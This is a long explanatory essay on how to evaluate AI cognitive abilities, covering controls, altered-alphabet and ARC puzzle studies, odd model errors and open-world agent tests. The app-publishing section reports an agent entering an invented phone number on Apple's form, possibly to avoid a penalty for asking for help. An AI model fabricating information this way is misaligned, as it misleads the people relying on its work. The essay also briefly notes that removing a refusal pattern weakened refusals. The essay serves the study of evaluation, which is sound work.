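Mitchell draws six principles from that work in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a talk at the 2025 NeurIPS conference, and also published them in *AI Magazine* in 2026. Mitchell advises evaluators to watch for their own tendency to see human traits in nonhumans, as when people mistake a monkey's expression of terror for a smile. They should doubt every hypothesis, including their own, and run control experiments to test rival explanations. They should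 also vary the test items, look for the mechanism behind a score, and separate competence (having an ability) from performance (displaying it under particular conditions). They should analyse errors and welcome negative results. Mitchell thinks that testing rival explanations may be the most important principle, and that AI researchers largely ignore it.

### Clever Hans

Clever Hans was a horse in Germany who seemed able to do arithmetic, read a clock and recognize playing cards. He answered questions by tapping a hoof. Observers first suspected his trainer was secretly giving him the answers, but Hans could still answer when the trainer was away. An official study in 1904 concluded that his abilities were genuine.

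The psychologist Oscar Pfungst tested another explanation, that the questioners were unintentionally giving the answers away. He varied whether the questioner knew the answer and whether Hans could see the questioner's face. Neither change would have mattered if Hans could calculate, but Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer, and also when he couldn't see the questioner's face. Pfungst concluded in 1907 that Hans was using slight changes in the questioner's expression as a cue to stop tapping. Hans could detect these changes in Pfungst's own face even when Pfungst tried to suppress them.

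The earlier check had ruled out only help from the trainer, because any other questioner who knew the answer could give the same signs. Controls in AI testing have similar limits. For example, keeping test items private guards against memorized answers but not against a shortcut that also works on the private items.

### The infant helper studies

In 2007, researchers reported that infants as young as six months prefer individuals who help others. The infants watched a wooden circle with googly eyes try to climb a hill and slide back. In one scene a triangle pushed it to the top, and in another a square pushed it down. When the infants could then reach for either shape, almost all chose the helper. The researchers also checked whether infants preferred upward movement or objects that seemed alive, and found no clear preference in those controls.

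Scarf and colleagues noticed in 2012 that the climber bounced at the top of the hill after the triangle helped it, but did not bounce in the hindering scene. They repeated the experiment with the bounce in the helping scene, in the hindering scene, or in both. The infants tended to choose the character from the scene with the bounce, and when both scenes had one, they split evenly between the two characters.

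Hamlin, the 2007 study's first author, replied in 2015 with new experiments suggesting that small changes in Scarf's scenes might have hidden that the climber was trying to reach the top. If so, the infants had no help or hindrance to recognize. In 2024 a third group published a much larger replication from 37 laboratories, which found no significant difference between how often infants chose the helper and the hinderer.

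The replication is strong evidence against the original claim, but it doesn't prove that the bounce caused the original result. That result may have been partly due to chance, in which case there was less to explain than either side thought. An evaluator who hears of a surprising AI ability can save effort by repeating the test on a larger sample before looking for the cause of the ability.

Mitchell presents the dispute as an example to follow because each group designed an experiment to address a specific weakness in the previous one. Such exchanges are rare in AI evaluation, but one took place over whether language models can reason by analogy.

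### Analogies in an altered alphabet

Suppose the letters a b c d change to a b c e. What should i j k l change to? Most people answer i j k m, replacing the last letter with the next one in the alphabet. In 2023, Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that OpenAI's GPT-3 did better than the average of 57 university students on most types of these puzzles.

But GPT-3 had seen the ordinary alphabet many times in training, so it might have been continuing familiar sequences. Hodel and West tested this explanation in *Response* (2023) by giving people and GPT-3 puzzles in a made-up alphabet. Lewis and Mitchell ran a larger set of tests in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They moved 2, 5, 10 or 20 letters to new positions, or replaced the letters with symbols, and printed the new order above each puzzle. For example, if b and u had swapped places, the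 puzzle might change a u c d to a u c e.

On the simplest puzzles, people's accuracy stayed roughly constant across the alphabets, while the GPT models' accuracy fell sharply. Averaged over all the alphabets, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49%, GPT-4 45% and GPT-3.5 35%. The contrast was weaker on harder puzzles, such as those that also required reversing the order of the letters. On puzzles with one such complication, people averaged only 36% and GPT-4 27%, and people did much worse when symbols replaced the letters.

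In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) proposed that the models could reason by analogy but couldn't count. Solving a puzzle in an unfamiliar alphabet requires finding each letter's position in a list, which language models did badly. A version of GPT-4 that could write and run code did about as well as people. It used the code only to look up positions, and it did equally well on a second new alphabet.

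One group of failures supports their explanation. The model got nine out of ten puzzles wrong when it had to extend a sequence by skipping a letter. In those nine, it had not used code to measure the gap in the example and wrongly assumed that the next letter followed directly.

Other evidence fits the explanation less well. Lewis and Mitchell had checked that the models could usually name the letter before or after a given one in the new alphabets, which is most of what the simplest puzzles require. They also found a similar weakness in puzzles without an alphabet, where one number is missing from a grid. GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48% when the gap could be anywhere instead of always in the bottom right corner, while people's accuracy rose from 72% to 77%. GPT-4 correctly located the gap in all nine test cases, so it had apparently understood the format.

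Webb and colleagues also changed more than whether the system could run code. They told the version without code to give only its answer, while the version with code usually reasoned step by step. Some of the improvement may have come from this written reasoning. A third version, with written reasoning but no code, would have separated the two effects.

All these results are out of date, because they describe GPT models from 2022 to early 2024 that did not reason privately before answering. The underlying question is still open, according to *Alphabet-Sequence Analogical Reasoning Across Large Language Models* (2026), a November study that also uses a scrambled alphabet.

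A similar control on a more recent model found a smaller effect. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) replaced the digits that stand for colours in the ARC puzzles with symbols such as "?" and "&". Over two runs on the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was 77% and 81% with digits, and 63% and 67% with symbols. On ARC-AGI-2, it was about 23% with digits, and 17% and 13% with symbols.

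GPT-5.2 kept more than four fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score when symbols replaced the usual digits, so most of its success did not depend on the digits. Beger and colleagues attribute the drop to training on ARC puzzles in the standard digit code. Symbols may also be harder for the model to process, whatever puzzles it was trained on. An evaluator could test these explanations by keeping the digits but changing which colour each one stands for.

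### Right answers from unintended rules

Beger and colleagues' main experiment compared the rules that people and models gave for their answers. It used ConceptARC, a set of 480 puzzles in the ARC format. Each is about one of 16 simple concepts, such as inside and outside, and there are 30 puzzles per concept. In 2023 people scored 91% and GPT-4 only 25%, according to *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks* (2023). By 2025, OpenAI's o3 had reached 77% when it received the grids as digits, against 73% for people with one attempt per puzzle. (The earlier human figure probably allowed more attempts.)

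Each model had to state the rule it found as well as produce the final grid. The researchers compared these rules with the ones the puzzles' designers intended. A rule counted as "unintended" if it fitted the examples but missed the intended concept, and as "incorrect" if it did not fit the examples. The table covers only puzzles that the person or model solved. The models received the grids as digits and could run code.

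| Rule stated with a correct answer | o3 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 72.7% | 80.3% | 72.4% | 74.0% |
| Unintended | 20.9% | 9.5% | 19.7% | 3.2% |
| Incorrect | 6.3% | 9.1% | 7.9% | 4.1% |
| Unclear or missing | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 18.8% |

According to the summary in Mitchell's essay, about 70% of the models' rules were the intended ones, compared with about 90% of people's. The human figure leaves out the rules that nobody could classify. Counting all of those as intended would make it 93%, and counting none would make it 74%, about the same as for o3 and Gemini. The true figure is probably well above 74%, because people can understand a rule but explain it badly. Still, the size of the gap is less certain than the summary suggests.

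On a puzzle about which shape lies at the bottom of a stack, Claude used an unintended rule. It chose the colour that filled the smallest share of the rectangle around it. A shape partly covered by others often has gaps, so the rule worked on the examples and would have worked on all the test grids. It would fail on a stack where the bottom shape filled the largest share of its rectangle.

Other rules relied on the digits themselves. In a puzzle that required removing the top and bottom objects, Gemini sorted the objects by size, then by the number that represented their colour, and removed the first two. People saw coloured pictures, so they couldn't have found this rule. Nobody has tested whether people given tables of digits would take similar shortcuts, so part of the difference between people and models may come from the input format.

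The classification also required judgement. When four of the researchers independently sorted 192 rules, pairs of them agreed on 85% of the rules on average. When the models attempted 48 of the puzzles three times, a model's rule fell into the same category every time in only 54 to 56% of cases. A stated rule is therefore evidence about one attempt and may not describe how the model usually solves that puzzle.

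### Using one rule in five ways

A person who understands a rule can usually do more with it than solve one puzzle. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) tested this in five newer models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. For each of 400 public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, a model had to write a program for the rule, judge whether five new examples followed it, and invent an example of its own. It also had to repair a faulty example and work backwards from a finished grid to a possible starting grid.

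The models solved 63 to 89% of the puzzles in the ordinary way, but passed all five tests on only 21 to 58%. The tests also changed the ranking. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 was 24 points behind Claude on the ordinary puzzles, but the two scored about the same on the five tests together, at 39% and 38%. On 50 puzzles written for the study, no model passed all five tests more than 8% of the time.

Much of the drop may come from the number of tests rather than shallow understanding, because a model that must pass five tests has five chances to make a mistake. If it passed each test 90% of the time and its errors were independent, it would pass all five only 59% of the time. The researchers checked this on 20 puzzles for which GPT-5.4 had already passed every test. The model failed at least once in 25.5% of trials when given five different tests, and in 20.2% when given one kind of test five times.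 Varying the tests exposed some extra failures, but repetition alone would probably have produced most of the total.

The study also reports that models contradict rules they have stated correctly. When a model wrote a correct program but gave a wrong answer in another test, the program agreed with that answer only 21% of the time on the public puzzles. A low figure is expected, since a correct program should reject nearly every wrong answer, but it does show that most of these errors did not come from faithfully applying the program's rule.

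But each test took place in a new conversation, so the model may have inferred a different rule the second time instead of failing to apply the first. GPT-5.4's results varied a good deal between runs. It passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in the other, but on only 146 in both. Showing the model its own program during the other tests would help separate the two explanations.

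The study has no human scores on the five tests, so it can't show that people would do better. The models also mostly ran at low reasoning effort and are no longer the newest. The results are good evidence that an ordinary ARC score overstates how reliably those models could use a rule, but weaker evidence that they understood the rules less well than people do.

### What notes and stated reasons can show

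A model may state one rule and use another. In the ConceptARC study, when models received the grids as digits and could run code, the stated rule matched the model's own grid in 92 to 98% of the cases that the researchers could judge. If a model states an unusual rule that leads to the exact wrong grid it produced, the rule probably had something to do with the answer. A match on a correct grid is weaker evidence, because several rules may lead to that grid.

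A stronger check is to use the stated rule to predict a new answer. With Gemini's rule about size and colour numbers, an evaluator could give the colours different digits so that the rule would select other objects. If Gemini then removed those objects, that would be good evidence that it was using the rule. If it still removed the top and bottom ones, its explanation would probably be wrong.

Notes a system writes for its own later use can be better evidence than an explanation written for someone else. GPT-6 Astra wrote such notes while playing the ARC-AGI-3 games, and ARC Prize found that it developed a compact notation for them. One plan read "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", an ordered list of changes to the mechanisms coloured 8 and 10. Another note, "P=(24,20), empty, facing west", recorded that the player was at (24,20), carrying nothing and facing west.

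Astra depended on these notes in the standard harness, so they probably influenced what it did. An evaluator can check the details of the notes against the game. If a note gives the wrong position for a control and Astra then clicks on that position, the note explains the mistake. The evaluator could also change the note, as Cloos and colleagues did with their island agents, to see whether Astra's behaviour changes.

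The notes still leave out the private reasoning behind each plan. They are good evidence that Astra kept track of objects and rules, but they don't prove that it reasons in the same notation. The notation also may not be entirely new, since Astra had presumably seen many kinds of code and shorthand in training. Notes from the Provider Adapter runs may omit more of what mattered, because Astra's private reasoning carried over too.

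### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also study the numbers a network computes. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes earlier work that found a pattern of activity linked to refusing requests. Removing the pattern made a model refuse much less often, and adding it made the model refuse more. As in Pfungst's experiments, the researchers changed the suspected cause and observed whether the behaviour changed.

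Most such studies begin with a human concept, such as refusal or truthfulness, and look for it in the network. Pierucci and colleagues argue that a model may also use distinctions that people have no adequate concept for. Researchers might locate such a distinction, switch it on and off, and measure its effects without being able to say what it means. If a model used one to solve a puzzle, the rule it stated might only approximate that distinction in human terms.

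Part of the argument is mathematical. There are infinitely many possible finite descriptions, but they could all go on one numbered list. If a network's internal state can vary continuously, there are too many ways of dividing its states into two groups to fit on any such list, so there are more possible distinctions than descriptions.

The proof concerns an idealized network, and Pierucci and colleagues accept that it can't show whether a real model uses any of these distinctions. A real network stores its numbers with limited precision, so it has a finite number of states. In principle, someone could describe any distinction among them by listing the states on each side, although no one could understand the list. The same counting argument would apply to an idealized brain with continuously varying states, so it doesn't show that models are stranger than people. In practice, the proposal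 is useful as a warning that an evaluator who looks only for familiar concepts may miss the one the model is using.

### Whether an unintended rule is a defect

A few examples rarely determine a single rule. In one of the altered alphabets, x k l y w becomes x y l k w. The intended rule is to sort the letters into that alphabet's order, but swapping the second and fourth letters gives the same result. For h r q a j, sorting gives j r q a h and swapping gives h a q r j. Only the first answer counts as correct, although the example supports both.

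People also make errors that follow a valid alternative rule. Webb and colleagues found that such errors made up 39% of people's errors in Lewis and Mitchell's data, and 46% of the errors by GPT-4 with code. Counting them as failures to reason would underestimate both people and GPT-4.

Beger and colleagues object to treating a high score as proof of humanlike abstraction, but they do not call unintended rules wrong. They note that unfamiliar methods can be an advantage in science, for example in finding patterns in protein sequences. They also argue that models need to grasp human concepts for people to understand the models' explanations and work with them. That is a good reason to care which rule a model uses when people have to predict or supervise it, but it matters less when someone can check every result.

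So whether an unintended rule is a defect depends partly on where it stops working. Gemini's use of colour numbers is a defect for almost any purpose, because renumbering the colours leaves the puzzle unchanged but can change Gemini's answer. Another of its rules is harder to judge. In a puzzle about inside and outside, Gemini looked for black areas connected to the edge of the grid and changed any magenta cell that touched them to black. Beger and colleagues classify this rule as unintended because it relies on connections between cells instead of the idea of containment.

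Checking for a path to the edge is a good way to tell whether something is enclosed, and programmers often do it. The weakness is in the second step, which treats each cell separately. If a solid three-by-three magenta square stood outside every other shape, the rule would erase its border and leave the middle cell. An evaluator can find such weaknesses by building new puzzles on which the intended rule and the model's rule give different answers. If the two rules agree on every puzzle the system is likely to be given, the model's rule is a different method that works, but if they disagree on puzzles that matter, the original score overstated what the system could do.

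## Interpreting failures that no person would make

A wrong answer can mislead an evaluator as easily as a right one. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (Sato, 2026) reports that in January 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 could write complex simulations of fluid flow but could not tell whether the string 11000 has an even or odd number of 1s. A person who made that mistake would be very unlikely to be able to write the simulation, but a system with strange intelligence may combine abilities differently than people do. The evaluator therefore has to find out what caused the error before deciding how much it matters.

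### Competence and performance

*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance as how well a system's behaviour meets the standard for success on a task, and competence as the system's capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. A student without competence can perform well by cheating, and a competent student can fail because of panic.

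The psychologist Jean Piaget noticed that infants younger than about nine months don't search for a toy hidden under a cloth. He concluded that they don't understand that hidden objects still exist. Mitchell's essay recounts that many later psychologists think infants understand this much earlier. Piaget's task also requires memory and coordination, so an infant who has this understanding may still fail because they forget the toy or can't coordinate the movements needed to uncover it and pick it up.

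Language models can fail for similar reasons. In *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*, Hu and Frank (2024) tested 13 open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. One test used pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". They asked each model which sentence was more grammatical. They also checked, without asking the question, which sentence the model gave a higher probability.

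The models generally did better when measured by the probabilities they gave to sentences than when they had to answer a question. Some scored barely above the 50% expected from guessing on the question, but gave the grammatical sentences higher probabilities more often than that. The gap between the two measures tended to shrink as models got larger, although it stayed fairly flat in two of the five model families. A comparison based only on questions would therefore exaggerate the large models' advantage over small ones in grammar.

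The better measure depends on the claim. Someone studying whether a model has learned grammar can use the probabilities, but someone choosing a proofreader needs a model that can answer the question. Outsiders can't get these probabilities from many commercial models.

### Two human-centred biases

Millière and Rathkopf argue that researchers often check whether a language model has passed a test without having the ability being tested, but rarely check whether it has failed despite having that ability. They call the resulting mistake "auxiliary oversight": assuming that a failed task always shows a missing ability. They describe three side factors that can make a model fail at a task it is able to do.

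Such a failure can come from an extra demand in the task. In a study of long, nested sentences, people did better than language models at matching verbs to their subjects. But only the people had received instructions, practice and feedback. When another researcher, Lampinen, put a few examples in the prompt, the models did as well as people or better.

Another cause of such failures is too little computation. One experimental model can repeat its internal processing before it answers. It had to complete a sentence about someone who needed larger jars because something was too big. After a few repetitions it favoured "jars", and after more it favoured the correct answer, "glow sticks".

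Processes inside a network can also interfere with one another. Some small networks trained on clock-style arithmetic learned a general method, but answers they had memorized earlier still disrupted their results on new problems.

The other bias, mechanistic chauvinism, is to dismiss a working strategy because people don't use it. Suppose a network adds numbers by an unfamiliar method that works on sums it has never seen. Millière and Rathkopf would call this network competent at addition, but they wouldn't say the same of one that only looks up memorized sums. Critics may reply that people are the only undisputed example of thinking in language, so human thinking is the right standard. Millière and Rathkopf accept human thinking as a place to start looking, but not as a requirement.

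An evaluator could blame any failure on a side factor, so they need separate evidence that the suspected factor hinders the system. For example, Millière and Rathkopf treat counting letters as a side demand in the altered-alphabet puzzles, but the evidence for that is mixed.

*Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) warns of a double standard in which researchers expect near-perfect accuracy from models but excuse people's mistakes as slips. Researchers can avoid this by testing people under the same conditions as models and counting their slips as errors.

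### Adversarial examples and optical illusions

Researchers have disagreed about what bizarre errors mean since they first fooled image classifiers with adversarial examples, which are images altered in ways people can't see. Chilson and Schwitzgebel describe two interpretations. In 2015, Goodfellow and colleagues compared the classifiers to a "Potemkin village" because they work on ordinary images without understanding the categories. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues showed that classifiers respond consistently to features of the altered images that people can't see. In their view, the classifier is using real information in the image.

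Both interpretations can be partly right. A pattern too faint for people to see may help distinguish cats from dogs in ordinary photographs, so a classifier that uses it has learned something real. But the pattern isn't what people mean by "cat", and anyone who can add it to a picture of a dog can change the classifier's label. Ilyas and colleagues' result therefore weakens the claim that the classifier has learned only a façade, but the classifier still isn't safe to use where someone might tamper with the images.

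Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare errors that no person would make to optical illusions. People misjudge the lengths of lines in some drawings, and nobody concludes from this that people lack general intelligence. The comparison is a good argument against drawing that conclusion about AI systems from their odd errors, since both kinds of error can come from a process that usually gives good results.

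The comparison with optical illusions is less useful for deciding whether to use a system. Most illusions rarely matter in daily life, and people who know about one can check it with a ruler. Designers of signs and instruments also have long experience with human eyesight. But a classifier's blind spots may be unknown until it fails, and an attacker can search for them. An image altered to exploit one may then cause the same error in every copy of the classifier.

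Some blind spots can show up without an attacker crafting the input. Sato points out that adversarial images are unnatural, whereas 11000 is a short, ordinary input. GPT-5.2 also judged a string of 11 parentheses to be balanced, though an odd number of parentheses can't be. A program that handles status codes or computer code could encounter such strings in normal use.

### Predicting errors from training

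Evaluators can look for blind spots more efficiently if they have a theory of where those should be. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) derive such a theory from the main task a language model is trained on, predicting the next word of internet text. Biologists reason similarly about animals. Clark's nutcracker is a bird that hides thousands of seeds each year, so it should have a good memory for places. It does better on tests of spatial memory than a related bird that depends less on hidden food.

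McCoy and colleagues predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on equally complex rare ones. They also predicted that models would be more accurate when the correct answer is a probable piece of text, even if the task has only one right answer. They expected the probability of the input to matter too, but less.

"Embers of Autoregression" tested GPT-4 on shift ciphers, which replace each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. Decoding takes the same steps whatever the message, yet GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a probable sentence and only 13% when it was an improbable one. It also did much better with a shift of 13, which internet forums use to hide spoilers, than with rarer shifts. Given an ordinary sentence encoded with a shift of 12, it wrongly answered "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

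Bayes' rule gives a reason to expect fluent errors like this:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

The left side is the probability of an answer given the coded message. On the right, the first term measures how well the answer fits the message, and the second is how common the answer is. A perfect decoder would give every wrong answer a fit of zero, so frequency would make no difference. Suppose an imperfect decoder finds that a rare sentence fits 20 times as well as a common one, but the common sentence is 1,000 times as frequent. The decoder will still favour the common sentence by 50 to 1. McCoy and colleagues claim only that models' training should lead to similar behaviour, not that models literally do this calculation.

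The theory predicts which tasks are harder, not which are impossible, so it doesn't justify concluding that a model that fails a cipher lacks the ability to solve it. Some of the effect may also occur in people, because the improbable sentences had their words in a scrambled order and people can also use familiar phrases to correct their decoding.

Later models trained to reason before answering do much better but still show the pattern. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) found that the accuracy of OpenAI's o1 on ciphers ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. On some tasks, accuracy no longer showed which version was harder for the model. It scored 100% when forming acronyms from first letters and 99.9% from second letters, but used far more reasoning tokens on the second letters. Evaluators can therefore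 use reasoning length to find weak areas before they cause errors.

DeepSeek's R1 showed a similar bias towards familiar text in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025). It decoded a message correctly but often expressed doubt about the result because it "does not make sense in English". When encoding a message, it worked out the letters correctly but gave a wrong final answer.

By April 2026, even models that didn't reason first could decode a message with the common shift of 13, according to an informal test in *Can Large Language Models Understand Caesar Cipher?* (Sweigart, 2026). The message was ordinary English, so the theory would also predict success. A harder test would combine a rare shift with an improbable message.

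In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order under compression* (2026), deliberately damaged models lost facts with rare answers before facts with common ones in all three answer formats tested. The effect was about half as strong in the most fragile format, because models that still knew a fact often failed to follow the template. The study measured this in only two recall tasks, but it shows why evaluators have to separate the effects of training from those of the answer format.

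### Sorting an error by its cause

Four explanations cover most bizarre errors, and each calls for a different follow-up test. Checking them in the order below starts with the cheapest.

| Explanation | Follow-up test | Result that supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Setup fault | Inspect the exact input, output and grading, then rerun the item | The error disappears after a repair |
| Side demand | Keep the problem but change the answer format, or allow more working | The system succeeds without the demand |
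| Narrow blind spot | Try many close variants and other tasks that need the ability | Failures cluster around one feature |
| Missing ability | Try easy and varied tasks, with instructions, examples and time to work | The system still fails nearly everywhere |

A failure can come from the test setup, as with the memory problems in ARC Prize's harness, or from the grader. When Sweigart tried the cipher on Claude Opus 4.6, a safety filter paused the chat. A grading program that marked this as a wrong answer would have measured the filter rather than the model's ability to decode.

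A test of whether a side demand caused a failure should change as little else as possible. Sato instructed GPT-5.2 to answer multiplication problems with only an integer, and it made its first error on 127 × 82. Letting it write out the steps would show whether it lacked a method or only the space to work through one. Lack of space is a weaker explanation for the parentheses error, because the version of GPT-5.2 that reasons before answering often made the same mistake. Another useful test keeps the demand but makes the problem trivial. If a model can't answer 1 + 1 in the required format, the format is probably the obstacle.

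A blind spot and a missing ability differ in extent, so there is no sharp line between them. If a system fails on the string 11000 but passes on 20 randomly chosen strings of similar length, its failure rate on such strings is probably below 14%, at 95% confidence. Further tests could vary the number of 1s or replace the digits with letters to find what triggers the error.

### The car-wash question

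A question that spread online in February 2026 shows how these tests work together. The question was whether someone who wants to wash their car should walk or drive to a car wash 50 metres away. All four chatbots in the original post recommended walking, although the car has to be there to be washed.

In *The Model Says Walk*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the distance for seven open models. Six favoured walking at short range and switched to driving only somewhere between 200 metres and 3 kilometres. The need to bring the car made driving more likely at every distance, so these models had not ignored the requirement completely, but its effect was too small to outweigh the short walk.

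The seventh model favoured driving throughout, but only because it had little default preference for walking. To separate such defaults from attention to the requirement, Li and colleagues wrote 100 pairs of questions in which a small change removes the requirement. For example, someone going to the car wash only to buy a gift card can walk. They scored ten models on selectivity, the rate of choosing the more demanding action when it is necessary minus the rate when it isn't, so a model that always recommends driving scores zero.

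Claude Opus 4.6 chose correctly almost every time when the requirement applied, but it also chose the demanding action in 18% of trials when the requirement didn't apply. The ten models made this second error 12 to 39% of the time, compared with 10% for people. The human rate is somewhat too low, because the same people's answers determined which questions to keep. The models also still made the original error. When an object had to be at the destination, they chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 92 to 100% for other hidden requirements. Their weakness therefore extends beyond one viral question, but it isn't a general inability to notice unstated requirements.

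Paired questions also help evaluate a fix. In *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning* (2026), a structured reasoning prompt led Claude Sonnet 4.6 to correctly recommend driving in 100 of 100 trials. Inside the longer prompts of a working product, the same instructions succeeded in only 0 to 30% of trials. The model's answers mentioned that the car had to be there, but the study asked only the original question, so it didn't test whether the prompt would also make the model recommend driving to buy a gift card.

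Li and colleagues tested three prompts on each of four models, and only one of the 12 combinations reliably improved selectivity, by about four points. Another prompt, which told DeepSeek R1 to imagine that the main object or place was unavailable, made the model apply absent requirements 31 points more often. The grading also needed a control, because an AI judge that had been told about the original requirement marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong when the requirement no longer applied.

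### When a failure should lower the overall judgment

A failure caused by a setup fault shouldn't count against the system. A failure caused by a side demand shouldn't lower the estimate of the ability being tested, but it should lower expectations for any job that includes the same demand. For example, a model that knows the law but can't fill in the required form is a poor choice for filing claims until someone fixes this.

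When judging a system's general intelligence, the range of tasks it fails matters more than how strange its failures are. One absurd error shows little about its other abilities, but repeated failures across many ordinary tasks should lower the estimate of its general intelligence. So should the loss of an ability that many other tasks depend on. Rare errors also add up over a long job. If each of 50 steps has an independent 1% chance of an uncorrected error, the chance of at least one error is about 39%.

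Average accuracy can hide where such errors occur. Sato proposes measuring a zero-error horizon, the largest problem size up to which a model makes no mistakes. Two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models each scored 98.6% on multiplication up to 99 × 99, but the smaller model made its first error when one number reached 34, and the larger when one reached 43. However, a single error on an easy problem can sharply lower the horizon, and rewording the question moved one model's horizon from 26 to 43. The measure is therefore more useful as a warning about particular inputs than as an overall rating.

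The evaluator should estimate how often the trigger occurs, what an error costs and whether anyone would notice. Suppose a system processes 10,000 invoices a month and misreads one in 2,000, or five a month. These errors hardly matter if each costs $20 to correct. But if each sends $50,000 to the wrong account, they could cost $250,000 a month, and the system needs an independent check even if its error rate is lower than a clerk's. A second copy of the same model would be a poor check because it may misread the same invoices.

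## Giving the system long tasks in the real world

Some jobs, such as publishing an app, take days, depend on people outside the evaluator's control and have no answer key. To test a system on this kind of job, some evaluators give it one real task, let it work for as long as the task needs, and then read closely what it did. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues call this open-world evaluation in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026). Their project, CRUX (Collaborative Research for Updating AI eXpectations), has tested whether AI agents can publish an iPhone app and whether they can do AI research.

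### What makes an evaluation open-world

Kapoor and colleagues use five criteria for this kind of evaluation. The system works in a real setting, with live users or services. The task would take a person days or weeks. The evaluation includes only one task or a few. People may step in when the system meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability under test. The evaluator judges the work mainly by reading logs of what the system saw, wrote and did, and relies less on an average score.

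No single criterion decides whether a test belongs in this category. Claude Plays Pokémon took place in a video game, which is a closed environment, but it qualifies because it was one very long task that people judged by watching. A Claude model spent about 80 hours stuck in one part of the game. METR's time-horizon tests nearly qualify because METR also reads logs, but they use many predefined tasks in closed environments.

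Benchmarks can overstate how well a system will do on long real-world tasks, partly because developers can train on tasks similar to those in the benchmark. A closed test environment also leaves out much of what goes wrong in the real world, such as vague requests and unexpected replies.

Benchmarks can also understate ability. An agent may fail a task because it meets a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep programs out, even if it could have done everything after that. A person can solve the CAPTCHA for it in one run but not in hundreds. Cost also leads benchmark designers to choose shorter tasks and smaller budgets. The app experiment cost about $1,000, so 200 runs of that size would cost about $200,000.

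Kapoor and colleagues want to know the best a system can do given ample resources and help with side problems. They call this its upper bound, although for safety policies a success counts as a lower bound.

### Publishing an iPhone app

In the app experiment, the researchers asked for a simple app because they were less interested in programming than in the steps that follow it. A developer has to sign the app with certificates, prepare screenshots and a description, post a privacy policy online, answer questions about legal compliance, and deal with Apple's reviewers.

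The agent was Claude Opus 4.6 running in OpenClaw, an open-source harness for long tasks. The agent controlled a virtual Mac, including the screen and mouse, and had accounts with Apple, GitHub and Gmail. The run would count as a success if the app appeared in the App Store. The researchers also counted how often the agent needed help, separating help required by Apple's rules or a technical fault from help a better agent would not have needed.

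The evaluators told the agent that this was a test, since a success would count whether or not it knew. Avoidable requests for help would count against it, but it could hand over obstacles such as CAPTCHAs without penalty.

Two trial runs exposed faults in the setup, which the researchers fixed. They stopped these runs before submission to avoid filling Apple's queue with tests. Setting everything up took about eight hours of human work and $50 in model fees.

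In the main run, the agent took about 45 minutes to build a breathing-exercise app, publish the privacy policy, fill in the forms and submit the app. Apple approved it ten days later. The agent needed help five times, four of them because of Apple's rules or a fault in the setup. For example, Apple blocks simulated clicks on some security screens, and OpenClaw crashed once. In the other case, the agent couldn't find login details it had received earlier. A researcher suggested using them again, and the agent then found a separate access key in its files that let it continue without logging in.

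The agent's other error was entering a phone number reserved for fictional use on Apple's form instead of asking for a real one. Apple approved the app anyway, and the researchers discovered the invented number only in a later review. They suspect that counting the agent's requests for help may have encouraged it to invent an answer. An evaluator who uses such a count could tell the agent that inventing information is worse than asking for it.

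Building and submitting the app cost only about $25 of the $1,000. Nearly all the rest went to checking whether Apple had replied, because the researchers had set OpenClaw to wake the agent every five minutes instead of the usual 30. Partway through, without being told to, the agent began keeping shorter notes and handing these checks to subagents, which had less text to read. This cut the running cost to $3 an hour from $35, a rate that would have come to $8,400 over ten days.

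The published app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its picture in the store has obvious formatting errors, so Apple's approval is a weak measure of quality. Because the reviewers raised no objections, the experiment did not test how the agent would handle a rejection.

The researchers told Apple's product security team about the result four weeks before publishing it, because spammers could use the same method. A spammer would need to do the setup only once. At $25 each, a thousand submissions would then cost $25,000, plus the cost of monitoring them.

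### Shadow evaluation of AI research

Anyone can check whether an app is in the App Store, but judging research is much harder. AI developers sometimes submit AI-written papers to conferences whose reviewers don't know who wrote them. These reviews are unreliable. When NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers, the committees disagreed on about a quarter of them. A developer can also submit many papers and announce only the acceptances. If a poor paper has a 10% chance of getting in, a developer who submits ten has about a 65% chance of getting at least one accepted.

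In July 2026, the CRUX team tried another method, which it calls a shadow evaluation (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026, *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*). The team took the central questions of two NeurIPS submissions that were not yet public and had an agent work on each question without seeing the paper. Researchers who had written the original paper then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The agent can't look up the answer, and the graders have spent months on the same question.

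One question was whether researchers can measure and control a language model's personality traits by changing its weights. The other was how to build an alarm that detects when a model for tabular data has become less accurate on new data, before anyone knows the correct answers.

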